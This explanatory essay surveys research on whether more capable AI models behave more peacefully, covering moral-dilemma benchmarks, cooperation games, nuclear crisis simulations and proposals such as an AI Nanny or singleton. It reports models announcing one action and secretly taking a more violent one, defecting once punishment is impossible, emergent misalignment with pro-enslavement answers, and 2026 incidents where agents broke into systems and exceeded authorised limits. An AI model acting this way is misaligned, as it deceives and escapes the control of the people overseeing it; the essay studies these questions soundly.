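Arguments that intelligence would make machines peaceful once had to rely on examples of intelligent people. Researchers can now also give AI systems of different abilities the same moral dilemma or game and compare what they do. Nearly all of these studies use large language models, which learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing and are then trained further as assistants. More capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but their behaviour is much less consistent and depends heavily on who trained them.

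### Agreement with human moral judgements

The best evidence for a link between capability and peacefulness comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing somebody. For example, they might have to choose whether the car kills two elderly pedestrians or one young passenger. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) put dilemmas of this kind to 52 models. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including the number of potential victims, their age, whether they were people or pets, and whether the pedestrians were crossing the road legally.

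The researchers calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of survival. Among human participants, being a person instead of a pet raised that chance by about 60 percentage points, or 0.6. The researchers then measured each model's distance from humans by squaring the differences between its nine numbers and the human ones, adding the squares and taking the square root. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on every factor would be at a distance of √(9 × 0.3²) = 0.9. The median distance was 0.9 both for commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude and for open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For all open models together, the median was 1.2.

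Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 versions of models, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. The distance from human judgements shrank with size roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where D is the distance and S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore be about 21% closer, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models.

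So the link exists, but it is slow and uneven. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was at a distance of 0.8 from people, and its successor of the same size, Llama 3.1, was at 1.6. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest to people in the earlier study, at 0.6, while most of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0.

A smaller distance is also not always a moral improvement. The human participants tended to spare high-status people over low-status people, and fit people over unfit ones, so a model scores better if it does the same. Many models tended to spare the less fit, which counted against them, although Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that they may have been favouring people who seemed vulnerable. Because any departure from the human average increases the distance, a model that judged better than people do would score worse than one that matched them.

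The models also only chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in an imaginary accident. A hired killer could give the popular answer to every dilemma. The test measures moral competence, so it supports only the weaker reading of the moral argument's first premise, that a very capable machine would know what people consider wrong.

### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

Games come closer to testing motivation, because a player has to choose between its own score and everyone else's. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game with four players. Each player either keeps its money or puts it into a shared pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player who contributes 10 adds 20 to the pot but gets only 5 back, and so loses 5. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 20 instead of 10.

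The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Each model played a single round 100 times.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Rounds in which it contributed | Reasoning model | Rounds in which it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
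| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

The reasoning model contributed less than the ordinary one in all four pairs. Cooperation fell sharply in OpenAI's and Google's models and hardly changed in Anthropic's, while DeepSeek's ordinary model was already uncooperative.

OpenAI may have trained o1 differently from GPT-4o in other ways, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. In one trial, one of the steps GPT-4o produced for itself was to ensure its self-interest, although the game did not require players to care only about their own money.

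In a single round, keeping the money always earns more, and a model that assumes it should maximise its own score will work this out if it thinks for long enough. Reasoning only helps it find a better way to reach a goal it already had, as it did for the imaginary planner who armed both sides to raise output.

Groups of reasoning models also did badly over ten rounds, when they could have gained by cooperating. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for four copies of o1. When two of each played together, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and the group's cooperation fell below 50%. By contrast, the higher-scoring students in Proto and colleagues' study learned to keep a profitable arrangement going. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, because the students knew how likely another round was, whereas the models were told only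 that future interactions were uncertain.

An AI that stopped people from fighting would have to intervene in other people's disputes. The same study tested a simple form of this with a game in which a player sees someone treat a third person selfishly and can pay to punish the offender. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time, and o1, a reasoning model, only 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less often than its non-reasoning counterpart, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished more often. Reasoning therefore had no consistent effect on how often models punished.

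In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how many tokens to contribute to it. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its members. Only one of the groups let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as human players in an earlier experiment, while OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4. In one round, o1-mini's written reasoning was that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

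However, another of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned for longer. It gave 9.3 tokens on the low reasoning setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high, though the last figure comes from a single run. All the reasoning models were OpenAI's, while the ordinary ones came from three developers, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of the developer. To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people mostly punished.

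Later studies complicate the idea that reasoning causes models to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reason first. Cooperation recovered most when a contract tied payments to each player's actions, or when players could hand the decision to a third party. Rational states that cannot trust each other's promises need similar arrangements. Repeated play also helped, but far less when partners kept changing.

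*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) argues against describing reasoning models as simply less sociable. Emotion affected how much ordinary models cooperated. It had no overall effect on how much reasoning models cooperated, but it still influenced how much cooperation they expected. Reasoning models were also better at distinguishing games that look alike but have different incentives. If this is right, reasoning makes a model's cooperation depend more on the situation, which would be good when the situation rewards cooperation but bad when it doesn't.

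In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models did not show this drop, and several cooperated more than people throughout. A model's steady cooperation may reflect a failure to detect that its incentives have changed rather than good character, and a more capable model would be less likely to miss the change.

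### Similar skill, different conduct

The widest comparison so far is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games in nearly 52,000 trials. The models were fairly similar in the skills the games demand. Their coordination scores, for example, ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. But in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off versions of the game.

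The company that built a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Affonso concludes that cooperation depends mainly on how each company trains its models. He can't observe that training directly, but it is hard to see what else one company's models would share.

Affonso also found the best evidence that more capable models behave better. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four larger models between 69% and 72%. Among OpenAI's recent models, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. He suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in the text they learn from.

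Intelligence alone does not seem to make models cooperative, though, because cooperation rose in newer models from Google and fell in newer small models from OpenAI. Google's rate went from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's went from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Part of OpenAI's fall may be due to size, since Nano is a smaller class of model than Mini, but GPT-5 Mini also cooperated far less than GPT-4o Mini.

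### Simulated nuclear crises

Games played for points are very different from war, so some researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate conflicts in simple scenarios of this kind. In another experiment that year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are much less capable than the best current ones.

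*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three much more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

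In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a country. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. Eight of the options ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly.

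The models were skilful. Claude, which won 8 of its 12 games against the others, usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, and so built trust. Once the fighting approached the nuclear level, it often acted more violently than it had announced. When two copies of Claude played each other, they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, even though they had every reason to understand each other. That was a single game, but it counts against the idea that two intelligent sides will see that fighting is wasteful and settle.

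GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline, but in only 17% of games without one. It won 75% of the games with a deadline and lost every game without one that it played against another model. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded peaceful answers and made the model reluctant to escalate, but that it escalated anyway when the alternative was certain defeat. He points out that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

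In one of those games, GPT-5.2 appeared cautious for 18 turns against Gemini, then ordered a series of nuclear strikes. It described them as strictly limited to military targets and avoiding population centres. The accident rule turned the strikes into all-out war. The model evidently treated killing civilians as worse than killing soldiers, but this influenced its choice of targets and did not stop it from ordering a nuclear attack.

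These games support only limited conclusions. Payne told the models to play national leaders, described some of those leaders as tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalates may be playing its assigned character convincingly, which doesn't show that it would escalate outside that role. It might also behave differently if it had real missiles and knew it. Payne had no weaker models or human players in his tournament, so he can't tell whether greater capability makes war more or less likely. But the games are evidence against the view that models as capable as these will seek peace without being asked.

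### Separating capability from training

Larger models agree more with human morality, possibly because developers put more work into making models behave as they make them more capable. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Myers and Everett attribute the link between capability and moral agreement largely to work of this sort.

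Takemoto has some evidence against that explanation. If better training were responsible, newer models should do better than older ones of the same size, and he found no sign of this. But 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to look for a trend. He also mostly used versions that had already been trained to follow instructions, because versions without that training often give unreliable answers. He accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of size from the effects of everything that tends to come with it.

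A more direct test is to keep a model's ability roughly the same and change its training. Rivera and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison of this kind because it included a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be a helpful and harmless assistant. That version was the most violent and unpredictable model they tested. But such versions also follow instructions poorly, so some of its escalation may have been confusion.

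Jan Betley and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about violence or how AI should treat people. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, and some said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

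The flawed code itself apparently didn't cause the hostile answers, because they disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a security class. The model seems to have learned something more general from the examples in which the assistant deceived the user, perhaps that it was the sort of assistant that harms people. The hostile responses were still only answers to questions, and most of the model's answers remained harmless. But 6,000 short pieces of code are a tiny amount of training compared with what GPT-4o had already had, so it's very hard to believe that they removed enough intelligence to explain the change.

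Other researchers have changed the text a model first learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of documents. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while adding ones about AI systems that behave well cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

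This supports part of Heylighen's argument, that a language model takes in human values along with human knowledge. Those values depend heavily on the choice of text, since two models of the same size ended up with quite different values because one was trained on more text about well-behaved machines. Science fiction may also have an influence, because a language model learns what people expect an AI to do partly from what they have written about AI, including stories about Gort and Colossus. But nobody has shown that any particular film or novel has such an effect, and Tice and colleagues wrote the extra documents for their experiment.

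These experiments don't rule out that capability has an effect of its own. Larger models might learn human norms more thoroughly from the same text, as Affonso suggests. But a developer could use the same methods to make a model ruthless, and nothing in the results suggests that this would be harder with a more capable model.

### Incidents in 2026

Some of the most capable systems have also done real damage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1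 Astra, that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. These cases involved computer intrusion or disobedience, not physical violence. They also don't show that more capable models have worse motives, because a weaker model with the same motives would probably have failed to break in.

### What the last round suggests about a superintelligence

None of the systems in these experiments is a superintelligence, and a trend among language models may not continue far beyond the range researchers measured. An especially important difference is that people can still correct, retrain or switch off today's models, but might be unable to do so with a superintelligence.

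The final round of a repeated game slightly resembles that situation, because nobody can punish a player for what it does then. Game theorists therefore expect a player who wants only points to defect in that round. If both players foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't usually play this way, and they typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round.

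Affonso told the models he tested that the prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, and its cooperation rate stayed above 54% until the ninth. It never cooperated in the tenth. Its written reasoning also shifted from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. Someone who saw only the first nine rounds would have thought the model fairly cooperative. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would also seem cooperative for as long as it needed to work with people.

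Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and still did so in 56.9% of last rounds, far more often than people do. Affonso thinks it may value cooperation for its own sake, and its reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit to the end. If so, this would be the most encouraging result in any of these studies, though it would still be largely due to Anthropic's training. But he can't rule out that the model just isn't inclined to reason backwards from the last round, in which case a model better at such reasoning might defect.

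## What stopping human violence would require

If a superintelligence valued cooperation for its own sake, knew what was right, and always did it, the first two premises of the moral argument would be true. The other two, that it would stop people from fighting and that it would use means they could accept, would still be in doubt, because moral people have never agreed about when to use force on someone else's behalf.

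### Whether a moral AI would police people

Suppose the AI learns that thirty militiamen will attack a village the next day and kill 200 people. It has armed drones and could kill the militiamen on the road.

An absolute pacifist would say that it must not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* cites Michael Allen Fox, who accepts that even military action to protect people from severe human rights abuses is unjustified. He doesn't think anyone should do something immoral to stop something worse. Most pacifists believe in resisting evil without violence, so a pacifist AI could warn the villagers, block the road or try to talk the militia out of attacking. If that failed, it would let the attack go ahead. Eric Reitan describes a more personal kind of pacifism, whose followers refuse to fight but may tolerate other people's decision to do so. An AI of that kind might not interfere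 at all.

Other pacifists make exceptions. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell considered themselves pacifists but supported the war against Nazi Germany. Russell thought that very few wars were worth fighting, so an AI that agreed with him might kill the militiamen but stay out of nearly every other conflict.

An AI that respected self-government might tell the country's government about the attack, offer to help, and do nothing more if the government refused. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that outsiders should not usually free a people from its own rulers, because people who haven't won their liberty themselves are unlikely to keep it. Staying out is hardest to defend when the government itself sent the militia.

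An AI that counted only deaths would kill 30 people to save 200. It would also have no reason to stop at the village, and if it could prevent more deaths by running the country, it would take over. People who judge actions by their consequences needn't go that far, because they can also count the loss of freedom and the fear of living under a machine.

Gort would fail most of these tests. Just war theory, an attempt to define when war is justified, permits some killing to protect the innocent but forbids deliberately killing bystanders. Burning a whole planet because some of its inhabitants are violent would mean deliberately killing bystanders.

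A believer could reply that a superintelligence would hardly ever need to kill anyone. For example, it could disable the militia's trucks overnight without hurting anybody. This is a strong reply, and it makes the conflict between being peaceful and enforcing peace much less common. But disabling the trucks is still coercion. The AI would also have to decide what to do about guns. If it disabled only the militia's, it would be taking sides, and if it disabled the villagers' too, thirty men with machetes might still win.

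### Three ways to word the instruction

Even if everyone agreed that the machine should stop human violence, somebody would still have to say what that means. Three invented instructions show how much depends on the wording.

The first is to minimise the number of violent deaths. If there are 500,000 a year, the machine could eventually reduce them to zero by making everyone infertile, since after about 120 years there would be nobody left to kill. Killing everybody at once could also count as a success. It would cause 8 billion violent deaths, the same number as 16,000 years at the present rate, so if humanity were expected to last longer than that, killing everyone now would result in a lower total.

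The second instruction is to minimise the rate of violent deaths per living person, which in this example is 6.25 per 100,000 a year. The machine must now keep some people alive, but it can reduce the rate to zero by locking each of them in a separate room. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" similarly restrict people to keep them safe. The designers could tell the machine to value freedom as well, but then they would have to say how much freedom a life is worth. Most countries, for example, choose not to ban alcohol, although a perfectly enforced ban would probably prevent many killings.

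The third instruction is to act against any aggressor. This is the best of the three because it gives the machine no total to reduce, and so no reason to empty the world of people or lock everyone up. But the machine needs a definition of an aggressor. If a man raises a bat and a woman shoots him before he can swing it, a machine that looked only at completed acts would identify her as the aggressor. Cheyney Ryan, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees a general problem here, because people who kill in self-defence do so before the attacker has carried out his intention. The machine would therefore have to judge what the attacker was going to do.

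Revolts are harder still. If the machine treats all force as aggression, it will have to stop the police from arresting murderers. If it exempts governments, it will protect every dictator from his own people. It could exempt only legitimate governments, but people fight civil wars over which government is legitimate.

In 1974, after years of drafting, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression between states that leaves the hardest cases to judgment. Using armed force first is evidence of aggression, but the Security Council may decide otherwise in the circumstances, and peoples under colonial rule keep the right to struggle for independence.

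Threats raise a similar difficulty. A country that masses its army on a border hasn't attacked anyone, but its neighbour may not survive if everybody waits for the attack. But if threats count as aggression, then so do nuclear deterrence and the machine's own threat to punish aggressors.

Some peace researchers also define violence to include "structural violence", meaning institutions and practices, such as racism, that stop people from flourishing. A machine that adopted this definition would have a reason to take charge of wages and schools.

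A superintelligence would probably foresee these cases better than its designers, and it could ask them what they meant. That would prevent many disasters. But a king and the rebels outside his palace would give it opposite answers, and it would have to choose between them.

### Predicting who will be violent

A machine that waited for people to attack would often arrive too late, so it would need to predict who was going to attack. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or 800,000, will commit a serious violent act this year. Suppose also that a detector correctly identifies 99% of them, or 792,000, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

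Even a detector this accurate would flag mostly harmless people, because "everyone else" is nearly 8 billion people, and 1% of them is about 80 million. Of the roughly 80.8 million people it would flag, only 792,000, or about 1%, would be real cases. If the machine locked up everyone it flagged, it would imprison about 101 harmless people for each violent one.

One could reply that a superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes. The table shows the effect of lower error rates, assuming that the detector still catches 792,000 violent people and that one in ten of them would have killed one person. Restraining them all would save 79,200 lives.

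| Harmless people wrongly flagged | Total wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are real cases | Harmless people restrained per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 1% | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 99% | 0.1 |

Better prediction helps. In the last row the machine saves ten lives for each harmless person it restrains, and many people would accept that. But it may not be able to predict violence that accurately, because some violence depends on accidents, such as whether two drunk men leave a bar at the same moment.

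But even with a known error rate, someone has to decide how many harmless people to restrain for each life saved, and people who agree on every number in the table could decide differently. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who applied his ratio would accept the last row but reject the middle one, where the machine restrains about as many harmless people as violent ones. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would accept all three rows, and someone who thought it wrong to lock up anybody for a crime they had not yet committed would reject all three.

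The answer also depends on what the machine does to the people it flags. Even 80 million mistakes might be tolerable if it offers people a taxi home or a conversation with a counsellor, but 8,000 is a lot if it puts them in prison for a year.

### A ruler that nobody can remove

The classic case for giving one authority overwhelming force is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes thought that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill each other, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Without a common power to restrain them, they have reason to attack each other out of fear, even if they would all prefer peace, and promises not to attack are worth little if nobody enforces them. Fearon's gunslingers have the same problem and need a sheriff to solve it. Hobbes concluded that people should agree with one another to obey a sovereign strong enough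 to keep the peace.

Hobbes also argued that subjects may not depose the sovereign. If they could remove him whenever they thought he had ruled badly, nobody could settle disagreements about whether he had, and they would soon be fighting again. Similarly, if one government could switch off a machine that kept the peace, every other government would need an army in case it did.

John Locke replied that this was like taking care to avoid polecats and foxes while being content to be eaten by lions. Jean-Jacques Rousseau compared peace under an absolute ruler to the peace of Ulysses and his men in the Cyclops's cave, where they waited their turn to be eaten.

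Hobbes's argument is also weaker for a machine than for a king. He thought a king would look after his subjects because his own wealth and strength came from theirs. A king also has to sleep and depends on soldiers who may refuse to fire. A superintelligence with its own factories and drones might have none of these limits, and people would no longer be equal to it even in Hobbes's minimal sense, because they couldn't kill it.

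*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes such an authority in more general terms. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence. It could stop arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, guaranteeing security while leaving people to pursue their different goals. This may be the most attractive version of the peaceful superintelligence people hope for.

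But Bostrom warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A badly governed country today loses people to its neighbours, falls behind them and may eventually copy them. A singleton would have no neighbours to put this pressure on it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom thinks that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he doesn't claim it will be good. His friendly superintelligence is friendly by definition, so somebody would still have to make it that way.

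### An AI Nanny with an expiry date

One way to limit the danger is to give the machine its power only for a fixed period. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagines a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans that has access to worldwide surveillance and controls many robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to create a far more intelligent AI safely, and would have to hand over control to such an AI within 200 years.

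Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposes programming goals into the machine rather than expecting it to work out for itself that it should be kind. These goals include helping to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death, which would presumably cover murder. The machine would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions.

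He compares the Nanny to government. He dislikes both, but suspects that without governments, gangs of armed thugs would run the world. As technology advances, it takes less money and skill to do enormous damage, and he doubts that human regulators can keep up. He calls the proposal "odious" and asks critics to suggest a realistic alternative that is less odious.

Goertzel responds to the fear that the Nanny would become a tyrant by saying that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. Rafizadeh likewise suspects that people who expect power to corrupt a machine are projecting. But Goertzel relies on programmed goals to keep the machine benign, while Rafizadeh hopes high intelligence might do so.

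The majority rule is a real safeguard, but it wouldn't protect a small minority that most people were happy to see mistreated. A strong majority might also oppose the constant surveillance the machine depends on, and then the machine could not use it.

Correcting mistakes is a bigger problem. Goertzel admits that the Nanny might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of being open-minded about misinterpreting them. When an imagined critic asks what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny was switched on, when it was too late to undo it, his whole answer is "Oops." If the chance of discovering such a flaw were only 1% each year, the chance of discovering one within 200 years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny with no time limit, designed to prevent the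 creation of vastly superhuman AI for ever.

According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to make safe because it would not keep rewriting itself to become more intelligent. He may be right that this would help keep its goals stable. But people would still have to choose the right goals, and even a machine only slightly cleverer than they are would need a definition of aggression.

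### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton wants a superintelligent AI to care about people rather than merely follow rules about them. According to Fortune (2025), he expects any intelligent AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doesn't think people can rely on dominating it. He therefore looks to the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother.

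A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code to remove its concern for people. In ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton answers that designers should make it not want to. A mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This answer is sound but incomplete. An agent that judges changes to its goals by the goals it already has will protect good goals as well as bad ones.

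Hinton doesn't expect this to work every time. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him saying "most of them" won't want to get rid of the instinct. He says in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* that only caring AIs will be able to protect people from rogue ones, and calls the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence consistently put human safety first. Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that after AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Goertzel told CNN that current models are "amoral" rather than evil and were just trying to complete their goals. Goertzel thinks concern for humans has to come from people, and he wants developers to instil morals in the models.

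If Hinton's proposal worked, the machines would fight rogue AIs on our behalf, but they might not stop us from fighting each other. A mother usually separates her own children when they fight, but she may also defend them against other people's children, and many loving mothers have supported wars. If an American company and a Chinese company each built a machine devoted to its own country's people, each machine might fight for its own side. The designers would have to make each machine care about all of humanity, and then decide what it should do when two countries want opposite things.
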